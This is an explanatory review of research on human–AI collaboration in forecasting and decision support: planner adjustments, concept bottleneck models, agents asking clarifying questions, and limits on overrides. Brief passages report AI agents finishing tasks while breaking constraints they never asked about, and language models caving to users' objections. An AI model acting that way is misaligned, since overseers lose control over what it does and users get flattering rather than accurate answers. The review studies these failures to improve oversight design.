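The damage from double counting depends on how large the double-counted effects are and how often they occur. In the earlier illustration, if the planner double counts a 10-unit holiday effect in one week out of ten, the error left after an adjustment rises from 20 to about 25. If the planner instead double counts a 40-unit promotion effect in one week out of four, the error rises to about 76, which is worse than the 56 left after a direct forecast. The fitted weight limits the harm by shrinking every adjustment, including the good ones.

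The radiologists who failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's made a related error. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and include it in a model of a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation. One main factor in their model is how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. The value of an answer to the adjustment question depends instead on how much the person adds to the model. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of work that combines human and machine forecasts, finds that combining them often improves accuracy but identifies the handling of correlated forecasts as a significant gap in the field.

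The easiest defence is to show planners the model's inputs. A planner who sees "public holidays" on the list can enter zero for that adjustment. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes research in which planners' adjustments for promotions improved accuracy, particularly when the statistical model didn't explicitly account for promotions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning* (Fügener and Schiffels, 2021) describes a planned test at a German university hospital in which some physicians would get an AI prediction of an operation's length and others would also get information to help them judge what the prediction included.

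But a list of inputs can omit effects that the model already predicts. A model that uses sales from the same week last year may predict the Christmas rise quite well without having "Christmas" among its inputs. Even a planner who reads the list carefully would then adjust for Christmas a second time.

Past adjustments can reveal things the list doesn't. The designer groups them by reason and checks how far off the model's forecasts were before anyone changed them. Suppose the planner added 10 units in each of eight holiday weeks, and the model's own forecasts for those weeks were on average 1 unit too high. The model had evidently already accounted for the holiday, so the final forecasts were on average 11 units too high. If the planner also added 40 units in each of twelve promotion weeks, and the model's forecasts were on average 36 units too low, the promotion adjustments were close to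 right. The software can show planners this record as they work. *Forecasting* cites a study in which a database of outcomes from similar past situations improved people's adjustments, though most of the evidence it reviews on this subject comes from laboratories.

If the planner double counts the holiday every time, the rule can even correct for it without anyone's help. The software has the holiday calendar, so the designer can add a term to the line:

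outcome − model's forecast = c + b × adjustment + h × holiday,

where holiday is 1 in holiday weeks and 0 otherwise. When b is close to 1, h comes out at about −10 and cancels the planner's addition. This fails if the planner adds the holiday only in some years, for the same reason that the software couldn't undo an inconsistent reading of the sales history.

Which information counts as private depends on the model, so an update can undo all of this work. If a new version takes the promotion calendar as an input, the rule still gives the planner's promotion adjustments a weight based on their record with the old version. The designer should change the list on the day of the update and, until enough new cases come in, probably lower the weight on adjustments whose reason is now among the inputs.

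When a language model makes the forecast, the designer can list the documents and data it received, but nobody can list everything it learned in training, which very likely included the dates of public holidays. The check on past adjustments still works, because it needs only the model's forecasts, the adjustments and the outcomes.

*JudgeCast* (2026) replaces the planner with a language model, and its design avoids part of the problem. The base forecast uses only past values of the series being predicted. The language model then rates the effect of every other variable on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. A separate step sets the size of the adjustment from past cases with the same combination of ratings, scaled so that a change of 10 on sales of 100 counts the same as a change of 100 on sales of 1,000. Because the base forecast doesn't use the other variables,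 its inputs are clearly separate from what the language model rates, except for regular events such as holidays, whose effects already appear in past sales.

*JudgeCast* tells its language model, in the instructions for reviewing old cases, that a wrong forecast doesn't identify which variable caused the error. A planner's single adjustment has the same drawback. Someone who expects 40 extra units from a promotion and 10 from a holiday enters +50. If the model already includes the holiday, the forecast is 10 units too high, and nothing in the record connects the error to the holiday.

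## Asking people about single factors instead of the whole answer

If the planner's form had separate fields for the promotion and the holiday, the company could tell which of them had caused an error. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units for an ordinary week and adds 4 for every shop in a promotion. Its records list ten shops, so it forecasts 140. The planner has heard that four shops have dropped out and changes the ten to six, which lowers the forecast to 124. The planner doesn't need to know how much each shop adds or have a view on total sales. If the forecast is wrong, the company can check the number of shops and the estimate of 4 units per shop separately.

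This only works if someone has chosen the right factors beforehand and the rule combines them sensibly.

### Models that predict the factors first

Some neural networks have this division of labour built in. An ordinary network goes straight from the pixels of an X-ray to a diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that first predicts features people have names for, such as "bone spur", and then works out the answer from those features alone. The features are the concepts, and they form a bottleneck because everything the network uses has to pass through them. If x is the image, g the part that predicts the concepts and f the part that turns them into an answer, then

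answer = f(g(x)).

A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image can change that one value, and f recomputes the answer.

Koh and colleagues built one model that graded knee arthritis from X-rays using ten concepts, and another that identified 200 species of bird using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The arthritis model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, but the bird model misidentified the species 20% to 24% of the time, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

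To simulate a person's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nobody used the system in this test, so the result shows how much perfect corrections would help, but not whether people would make them.

The gain also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained f on true concept values, the model beat the alternatives when all the concepts had been corrected but did slightly worse than them when none had. A designer who expects few corrections might therefore prefer to train f on the predicted values. In one version, the researchers emphasized the final grade so heavily that the concepts drifted from what their names described. Replacing those concepts with their true values made the grades slightly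 worse, so a field labelled "bone spur" is useful only if its number really tracks bone spurs.

### What people do with the fields

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such models to real users in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model.

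Seven of the twelve dermatology participants changed at least one concept, making 93 changes in all. The changes often made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and the diagnoses mostly didn't improve. This is probably because f weighs the concepts differently from a doctor. Someone can correctly report that a patch of skin is scaly, but the model may hardly use that fact. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

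Corrections looked more useful for one of the blackjack models, which the researchers had deliberately made worse by training it on differently styled aces and sevens. That makes sense, because people can correct a misread card, but this won't help if the model reads the cards correctly and plays them badly.

A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit under narrower conditions. It analysed data from 705 people. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". Others told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the model got eight of them right.

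| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average. About a third of those who could change them never did. Among people who did, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the model's answer, but there was no gain on emails. People who change concepts may be more careful in general, though Bogani and colleagues point out that this should have improved their email results too. They suggest that correcting concepts helps most when people find the overall task hard but the concepts easy. Most people can see whether a bird's chest is striped even if they have never heard of a Savannah sparrow, whereas whether an email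 contains "time pressure" is a matter of opinion.

People were fairly good at finding the model's mistakes. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But changes at those rates could still make the concepts less accurate overall. If a model gets 900 concepts out of 1,000 right, people would fix 33 of the 100 mistakes and spoil 45 of the 900 correct values. The changes would improve overall accuracy only if the model got fewer than about 87% of the concepts right. On emails, where the rates were 22% and 9%, the threshold is about 71%. This calculation probably understates how well people can correct concepts, since some will have changed a concept just to see what the model would do.

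In both studies, participants gave the final answer themselves and could ignore the model, so neither fully tests a design in which people may change only the concepts. The closest evidence, the accuracy of Furby and colleagues' models after people made corrections, is not encouraging.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves people to work out which concepts need correcting, which is a lot to ask when there are 112 of them. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that can either predict a concept or pass that single concept to a person. Training penalises every wrong value, whoever supplied it, and adds a cost for each question. If a mistake costs 1 and a question costs λ, the model should ask when

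chance the model is wrong > chance the person is wrong + λ.

Suppose asking a person carries a penalty of 0.1, and a model has a 30% chance of being wrong about the shape of a bird's beak. The model should defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time, because 0.3 is more than 0.1 + 0.1, but not to one who is wrong 25% of the time, because 0.3 is less than 0.25 + 0.1. For one photograph of a sparrow, a trained model deferred on only five of the 112 concepts.

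These experiments used existing labels and simulated answers in place of people. When the answers about concepts were unreliable, asking for them was no better than leaving every concept to the model. A designer therefore needs records of how well people judge each factor and how well they do on the whole task.

### Which factors are worth a question

A model can be bad at judging a factor that hardly affects the answer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out how to choose factors when an AI system has scored all of them and people have time to judge only a few. Their rule for a single factor is

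value of asking = relevance² × unexplained variance.

The unexplained variance is how much people's judgements of the factor vary from case to case in ways the AI's score doesn't predict. Relevance is how much the final outcome changes for each point of that unpredicted variation. The product is how much the answer would reduce the average squared error of the final prediction, assuming the outcome depends linearly on the scores.

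If a factor has a relevance of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 4, asking about it is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1. If a second factor has a relevance of 1 and an unexplained variance of 0.5, asking about it is worth 1² × 0.5 = 0.5. The first factor is the better one to ask about, even though the second matters twice as much per point, because the AI's score already predicts most of what a person would say about the second.

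The rule does not depend on the average gap between the AI's scores and people's. Suppose people would give three papers 3, 5 and 7 for originality, and the AI gives them 5, 7 and 9. The AI is always 2 points too high, which software can learn from past cases and correct, so asking a person would add nothing. Suppose people would also give the papers 4, 6 and 8 for clarity, and the AI gives all three a 6. The average gap is smaller, at 1.3 points, but no correction can recover the order of the papers from three identical scores. Clarity is therefore the factor to ask a person about, provided it affects the outcome.

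Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and ethics, and had three inexpensive language models score each one. They aimed to predict the average score that each paper's reviewers had given it. When the predictions used a model's scores for every aspect and human judgements on only three, their average error was within 0.013 points of the error with human judgements on all ten. With GPT-5-mini's scores, the error was 0.475 points, slightly lower than the 0.481 with all ten human judgements. Predictions from the AI's aspect scores alone had an average error of about 0.70 points.

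A language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered questions specifically for this study. The same reviews supplied the overall scores the researchers were trying to predict, which inflated the result. When Tan and colleagues took the aspect scores from one reviewer and the overall scores from the others, three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using AI scores alone and using everything, down from 94% to 98%. They don't claim to save reviewers time, because a reviewer has to read the paper whether the form has three questions or ten.

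Asking about two or three randomly chosen aspects gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than using the rule. Asking about the aspects where the AI and the reviewer seemed likely to disagree most was also clearly worse, as the example of the constant bias would suggest. But the rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims. Versions that adapted the questions to each paper did no better. For a conference like this one, a fixed form with those three questions would have worked as well, and the mathematics mainly helped to identify them.

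The rule requires past cases in which both the AI and people judged every factor. A company that starts asking people about only three factors will stop collecting such cases, and won't notice if a fourth factor becomes important. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random sample of cases a full human review, which would continue to provide the data.

### Agents that write their own questions

An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, can decide what to ask, so it does not need a fixed form. The agent must notice that something is missing, ask about it in a way the person can answer, and then use the answer properly. Recent tests have found problems with all three steps.

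Agents often fail to notice that their instructions are incomplete. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as which data were off limits. They ran five models in four software set-ups, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left out the constraints, agents finished the work just as often, but every finished run broke one of the missing rules, so the success rate was zero. The agents hadn't been told the rules, but they could have asked whether there were any.

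The agents rarely asked questions. Their questions received no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the results of the same agent under complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The second figure implies that agents missing the constraints asked a question in roughly one run in twenty. A missing goal stops the work, which probably prompts a question, whereas an agent can finish the task without noticing a missing constraint. This is a problem for oversight because the constraints are often what the overseer cares about most.

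Models also differ a lot in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work and Claude halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out for themselves when to ask. The test is demanding because each task had several gaps and an agent could pass only by resolving all of them. Training on this skill improved a mid-sized model's judgement about when to ask.

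Making agents ask more questions isn't enough. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. A language model played the users, who made each request in their own words and often left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about one of these missing requirements. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met didn't improve (43.4% without the rule, 42.1% with it). On tasks that involved taking an action and already had complete instructions, the compulsory question lowered the share from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with new conditions that weren't part of the task.

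In 60% of the cases where a user's own wording led to a lower score than the original instructions, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Only 17% of these cases lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned, and better questions would have helped mainly with those.

An agent can also ask for facts it could have looked up. *iPrefBench* (2026) divides missing details into those an agent could infer from the user's history and those only the user knows. The best agent asked for just 44.3% of the second kind. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or queue a question for the person. A successful search leaves the person free to answer another agent.

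Good questions seem to help, at least in programming. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from reports of software bugs, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, seemed to matter most, though the ranking of the kinds of information was uncertain. They then trained a small model to ask about facts that affected success and that a user could plausibly supply. For example, a user could plausibly supply the error message, but not the internal state of the cache manager. With answers from a simulated user, the coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs. It did equally well with questions from GPT-5, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per bug, compared with the small model's 3.0.

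The simulated user in that study could consult the complete bug report and never got tired or guessed. Real users will do worse on some questions. They may also know things that the original report left out, so it isn't obvious whether the simulation overstates or understates how well real users would do.

An overseer who can only answer an agent's questions can tell it very little, and only when it asks. If the agent never notices that a constraint is missing, the overseer never gets to state it. It seems sensible to let overseers volunteer facts at any time and to have them state the constraints before work starts, as Huang and colleagues advise.

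### A fact that fits none of the fields

Suppose the planner's form has fields only for details of the promotion. The planner learns that a strike has closed the supermarket's warehouse, so no stock will reach the shops next week. The form has no field for this, although it is the only fact that matters. Setting the number of shops to zero lowers the forecast only to the ordinary 100, and the planner would have to enter minus 25 shops to bring it to zero.

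If the fact were less extreme, a planner might well find false entries that produce the right total. The forecast would improve, but the record would contain the wrong number of shops, and the company would learn the wrong lesson about promotions from it.

More careful answers to the existing questions don't help either. In one of Pugnana and colleagues' experiments, the concepts didn't distinguish deer from cats. When the model could pass concepts but not the final answer to a person, the final answer was right 90.7% of the time. This rose to 91.9% when the model could pass on only the final answer, and to 98.4% when it could pass on both. These figures assume no penalty for passing questions to a person, though the model still gave the final answer itself in about 82% of cases. A form for single factors therefore works better alongside a way to send a whole case to a person.

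Koh and colleagues considered a technical fix that lets some information flow from the image to the answer without passing through the concepts, so the network can use features that nobody listed. But a radiologist who changes "bone spur" to "no bone spur" then can't be sure of removing its effect, because information about the apparent spur may also have reached the answer directly from the image.

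A factor can also be on the list and never be selected. Ethics was one of Tan and colleagues' ten aspects, but at most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so human scores for ethics hardly varied and the selection rule never chose it. The rule is designed to improve average accuracy, and a concern that is nearly always absent has little effect on that. But conference organizers would still want to know about a paper with a serious ethical problem. Tan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the process should pick out such factors in advance and always have a person judge them. In their data, this took one extra question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy.

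A field marked "other" is the obvious way to record facts that nobody foresaw. None of these studies tested one, but the earlier evidence suggests it would cause problems. If the field accepts a number, it works like a small overall adjustment, so planners can double count in it. It is also hard to weight, because a weight learned from vague hunches is wrong for a fact that settles the matter. Suppose past entries were mostly hunches, so the fitted rule multiplies them by 0.6. When the planner enters −100 for the strike, the software subtracts only 60 and forecasts sales of 40, even though the shelves will be empty.

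If the field accepts text instead, a language model has to infer what the words imply for the forecast. It could probably do this correctly for the strike. But it might change the forecast because a planner sounds confident, even if the planner gives no evidence, just as language models often give in when users object to a draft.

A designer could reduce both problems by asking for a source, as on the form for written drafts, and by having a second person review any entry that would change the answer a lot. If planners keep writing that a competitor has closed for repairs, such closures should have their own field and weight.

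People who simply disagree with the result can still use the field. A planner who sees the forecast of 124 and wants 150 can enter +26 and give "local knowledge" as the reason.

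## Limiting the size and number of changes

People can invent reasons for their changes, so a designer may prefer to limit the changes directly. The software could refuse changes that are too small or too large, or accept only a few changes. *Against your better judgment?* lists limiting adjustments as one of the basic forecasting principles that many organisations fail to follow.

In the experiment comparing restrictiveness with guidance, banning small changes made the forecasts worse, although company records seem to support such a ban. In Fildes and Goodwin's data, large changes tended to help, while small ones mostly wasted time. If a small change usually means that a planner is reacting to random ups and downs, one would expect software that rejects it to save effort with little loss of accuracy.

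### A ban on small changes

Goodwin and colleagues asked 130 business students in Sydney to act as forecasters for a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets. Each student forecast one product's demand for 41 months in a row. The software showed them past demand, a statistical forecast for the next month and a message board.

The statistical forecast took no account of promotions. In the nine months with a promotion, the board showed a description of it and the estimated effects of similar promotions. In seven other months the board showed only rumours, such as a manager's gut feeling or a long-range prediction of heavy rain. Some of these rumours contradicted each other, and when they did point in one direction, that direction was right 62.5% of the time. The other 25 months were ordinary.

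The students worked under one of three sets of rules:

- **No limits.** They could change any forecast by any amount.
- **A ban on small changes.** The software rejected changes of up to 31 units for products with steady sales and up to 51 units for products with erratic sales. The student could then enter a larger change or accept the statistical forecast.
- **Advice.** If students tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, a message warned them that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left a forecast alone in a promotion month, a message advised them to consider changing it. They could press a button to go against the advice.

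The researchers set the minimum sizes for changes below nearly all past promotion effects. The ban on smaller changes would therefore rarely have affected a student who adjusted only for promotions, and by roughly the right amount.

| | No limits | Ban on small changes | Advice | Untouched forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed, ordinary months | 21% | 15% | 16% | None |
| Forecasts changed, rumour months | 51% | 39% | 39% | None |
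| Forecasts changed, promotion months | 76% | 61% | 88% | None |
| Average size of a change | 23.2% | 31.2% | 16.9% | None |
| Average error, ordinary months | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Average error, rumour months | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Average error, promotion months | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| Average error, all months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

The ban reduced needless changes, but it also discouraged students from making useful ones. In promotion months, they attempted a change 64.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% for students without limits, and the software blocked some of those attempts. The changes that got through were also larger on average.

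In promotion months, when the students had something to contribute, those without limits cut the statistical forecast's error from 30.2% to 22.7%. Students under the ban cut it only to 28.9%, which eliminated more than four-fifths of the benefit. In rumour months, students under the ban changed fewer forecasts than students without limits but still had a much larger average error.

These errors compare the forecasts with the simulation's underlying demand before the computer added random noise, because nobody could have predicted it. When Goodwin and colleagues scored the forecasts against the final demand figures, the difference nearly disappeared: the error was 25.4% with the ban and 25.1% without limits. The ban didn't improve accuracy on either measure, but the evidence that it did real harm comes from the first.

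### How people got round the ban

The message that rejected a small change also stated the minimum size allowed, so a student who wanted to add 15 units knew that adding 32 would be accepted.

If the statistical forecast for a month is 100 and underlying demand is 110, adding 15 reduces the error from 10 units to 5. If the software rejects that change and the student adds 32 instead, the error rises to 22. In general, a change in the right direction improves a forecast only if it is less than twice the change needed, so large changes are unlikely to help in ordinary months.

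Students enlarged 35% of their blocked changes in ordinary months, and 93% of those enlarged changes made the forecast worse. In rumour months they enlarged 67%, and 79% of the enlarged changes made the forecast worse. Promotion months called for large changes, so enlarging usually helped. Students enlarged 71% of their blocked changes in those months, and 74% of the enlarged changes improved the forecast.

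These workarounds don't explain all of the damage. Going by the published percentages, students under the ban made about 520 changes, of which about 90 were enlarged versions of blocked ones. In rumour months, only 12% of the changes that the software never blocked improved the forecast, compared with 30% of the changes by students without limits. Students triggered the ban less often as the experiment went on, so some had probably learned to enter a large change straight away.

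Planners in the company data chose the size of their changes freely, so size was a useful clue to how good their information was, and banning small changes looked sensible. When software allows only large changes, planners with weak information make them too, and size becomes a much weaker clue.

It's less clear why the ban discouraged useful changes. Perhaps a student who was unsure about a promotion wanted to hedge by adding 20 units and, when the software wouldn't allow it, added nothing. But students under the ban also attempted fewer changes. Earlier rejections may have made them think the company didn't want adjustments.

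Students under the ban spent about as long on each forecast as those without limits. They learned to avoid the error message, but showed little sign of learning to forecast better.

The participants were students, not working planners, and they earned nothing for accuracy. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results, which were similar without the twelve students who behaved oddly, for instance by repeatedly lowering forecasts for promotion months.

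### Advice that people ignored

When the software advised students not to change a forecast, they changed it anyway 77% of the time in ordinary months and 78% in rumour months. They followed advice to make a change more often, but still only 48% of the time.

Students who received advice changed more of the promotion forecasts (88%), but their errors in promotion months were no smaller than those of students without limits. This may be because they made smaller changes. The advice covered when to change a forecast but not by how much.

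Goodwin and colleagues suggest that students may have disliked software that challenged a decision they had already made. A short warning also tends to be less persuasive than a vivid story about next month's weather. The researchers propose giving the advice before the person decides, or adding feedback on what happened when people ignored it. At a real company, planners might find a rumour even harder to dismiss if their boss passed it on.

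When asked whether forecasters in companies would accept the system, students under the ban rated it 3.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 among those who received advice. Designers therefore can't assume that people will prefer a suggestion to a rule, or that the more popular version will produce better forecasts.

Other advice has worked better. Arvan (2019), in *Guided Judgement for Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Sales Promotions*, tested two kinds of guidance in a laboratory. Both improved accuracy, but the benefit was clear only in the most complex version of the task, and neither was significantly better than the other. So the problem in Sydney may have been those particular messages rather than advice in general.

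### Asking for a reason

Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, had already tested three gentler methods. One kept the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it, and another made people record a reason for any change. Both improved accuracy.

Goodwin and colleagues report that having people record their reasons significantly reduced needless changes without making them less likely to make useful ones, which the later ban failed to do. Even having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced needless changes.

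Requiring a reason for each change makes sense if planners who have one can give it easily. Typing "half-price promotion, four shops" takes a few seconds, while a planner who only thinks 100 looks a bit low has to invent a reason or admit to not having much of one. A minimum size for changes can't separate these two planners, because the one with the hunch can enter a larger number.

An extra step doesn't always deter people from making changes, though. In the later experiment, students who received advice had to press a button to overrule it, and they mostly did. People in Goodwin's experiment were explicitly asked whether they wanted to make a change, whereas the students saw objections after they had already chosen one. That difference in timing might explain the results, but neither experiment isolated its effect.

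Goodwin's remaining method, which had people enter an adjustment to the statistical forecast instead of a revised forecast, was less successful. This is a small reason for caution about the adjustment question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, since entering +40 instead of 140 may not help much by itself. The question's benefit probably depends on telling people to count only private information and on fitting a weight to their answers.

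### How little freedom people need

A limit can also set a maximum on changes. Dietvorst and colleagues tested such limits mainly to find out whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they had a little freedom to change its output.

In their first study, 288 people forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Most of them first had to choose whether their own forecasts or a model's would determine their bonus. They read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule any 10 of the 20.

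The size of the limit hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Those who chose the model under these limits changed its forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, between half and two-thirds of what each limit allowed.

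In a third study, participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. The model's unadjusted forecasts were off by 18.2.

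People chose their own method in that round, but the researchers had randomly decided whether each person's options included adjusting with a ceiling or without one. Those whose options included the ceiling made smaller errors. Comparing people by the options they were given avoids the problem that those who picked the ceiling might have been better forecasters anyway. After the first round, people with a ceiling were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom.

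These results are especially favorable to a ceiling because the participants had only the same nine facts about each student that the model used. A tight ceiling therefore kept out errors and gave up very little. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

The findings on willingness also matter less when a company puts a model in charge and assigns people to review it whether they like it or not. Letting reviewers make tiny changes might still make them happier with the arrangement. That could be a problem if they came to feel they were overseeing the model when they had no power to correct a serious mistake.

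### Two overrides per vending machine

Unlike a ceiling on the size of changes, which makes a useful correction smaller, a limit on the number of changes can leave it intact if people choose well which changes to make. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested such a limit at a large Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. An AI system decides how to restock the machines, and workers supervise it.

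The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three policies. One group couldn't override the system, another could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override meant stocking less of a product than the system recommended.

| Policy | Inventory compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
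| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

With unrestricted overrides, the company held less stock but also sold less. With the limit, it kept about two-thirds of the stock reduction without hurting sales. The 1.28% saving is small for any one machine, about five items if the machine holds 400. But the policy costs almost nothing, since the company doesn't have to retrain its workers or redesign the algorithm.

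Workers under the limit could have produced this result by making fewer overrides of the same quality or by keeping the better ones. If they had dropped overrides at random, the sales loss should have shrunk roughly in line with the stock reduction, to about 0.8%. The absence of harm suggests that they chose better products to override.

Zhao and colleagues also checked this by estimating local average treatment effects. In this setting, such an effect is the average result of an override that happened only because the worker's policy allowed it. Comparing overridden products with all the others wouldn't give a fair answer, because workers may override products that were going to sell badly anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups of workers similar at the start. The basic calculation is

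effect of an override = change in average sales between groups ÷ change in the share of products overridden.

In a hypothetical example, if free overrides affect 10% of products and lower average sales across all products by 1%, each override reduces that product's sales by about 10% on average. If workers with a limit override 6% of products and average sales don't fall, their overrides don't reduce sales on average. This calculation assumes that the policy affects sales only through the overrides. In the experiment, estimates calculated this way confirmed that workers with the limit chose better products to override.

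A limit on the number of changes works only if people can tell their better ideas from their worse ones. Suppose a worker wants to cut the stock of five products. Two of the cuts would raise profit by 8 and 3, and the other three would lower it by 2, 4 and 6. Making all five cuts would lower profit by 1. If the worker is limited to two cuts and picks the best two, profit rises by 11. If the worker picks two at random, profit falls by 0.4 on average, so the limit reduces the damage but produces no benefit.

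Experienced workers gained the most from the limit, which fits this account because they are probably better at ranking their own ideas. The gains were also larger for products whose sales were still growing, much as Kesavan and Kushwaha found with new car parts. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, personalising the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%.

A company could also decide which of its workers' overrides to block. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where staff can override an algorithm's prices. One of the paper's two experiments blocked staff's price changes on products where a profit forecast predicted that the changes would do badly. This approach requires the company to predict which overrides will fail, whereas a limit on the number of overrides leaves the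 choice to workers, who may know things that the company's data don't show.

### Saving an override for later

A limit on the number of overrides is harder to work with when a reviewer handles cases one at a time, because using an override now leaves one fewer for later cases. A worker restocking a vending machine, by contrast, can probably compare its products before choosing two to change.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget of overrides. In their model, the reviewer sees how much an override would gain in the current period and then decides whether to use one. Write W(t, k) for the total gain the reviewer can expect with t periods and k overrides left, if they spend the overrides as well as possible. With t periods left, including the current one, the reviewer should override when

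gain now ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is what one more override would be worth in the periods still to come.

The simplest interesting case has two periods and one override. In each period, there is a 50% chance that an override could improve the outcome, and when it could, the average gain is 5. An override saved for the second period is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. The reviewer should pass up a gain of 2 in the first period but take a gain of 3, even though 3 is below the average of 5, because a saved override would go unused half the time.

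The bar is higher when more periods remain. Say that the possible gains are 2 and 8, equally likely, so they still average 5. With one override and two periods left, the reviewer faces three possibilities:

- There is a 50% chance that no gain is possible now, so the reviewer keeps the override, which is worth 2.5.
- There is a 25% chance of a gain of 2, which is below the bar, so the reviewer keeps the override and again expects 2.5.
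- There is a 25% chance of a gain of 8, which the reviewer takes.

The average is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.875, so in the first of three periods the reviewer should require a gain of at least 3.875.

How often the reviewer should override depends on whether a few cases matter far more than the rest. In all three rows below, the average possible gain is 5, so the bar in the first of two periods is 2.5.

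| Gains when an override can help | Chance of overriding in the first period |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50% |
| 2 or 8, equally likely | 25% |
| 1 nine times out of ten, otherwise 41 | 5% |

In the last row, the reviewer should almost always wait, because small gains are common and a rare large one is worth saving the override for. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common families of distributions, only the shape of the distribution of gains affects how often the best reviewer overrides. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold for overriding would also be a hundred times larger, so the reviewer would override just as often.

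The model shows how to use a budget of overrides but doesn't show why one is needed. Its reviewer knows exactly how much each override would gain and never makes a harmful one, so would do at least as well with no limit. The budget comes from outside the model, for example because a city has few housing places or managers will tolerate only so many exceptions. At the vending company, by contrast, the limit was useful because some of the workers' overrides did harm.

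This difference matters most near the end of a budget period. In the model, the bar for using an override falls to zero in the last period because unused overrides are about to expire. A reviewer who judges gains perfectly can safely use one on any improvement, however small, but a real reviewer with five left on the last day of the month may use them on hunches. Letting people carry unused overrides forward would reduce the pressure to use them up, as would a small allowance for each case.

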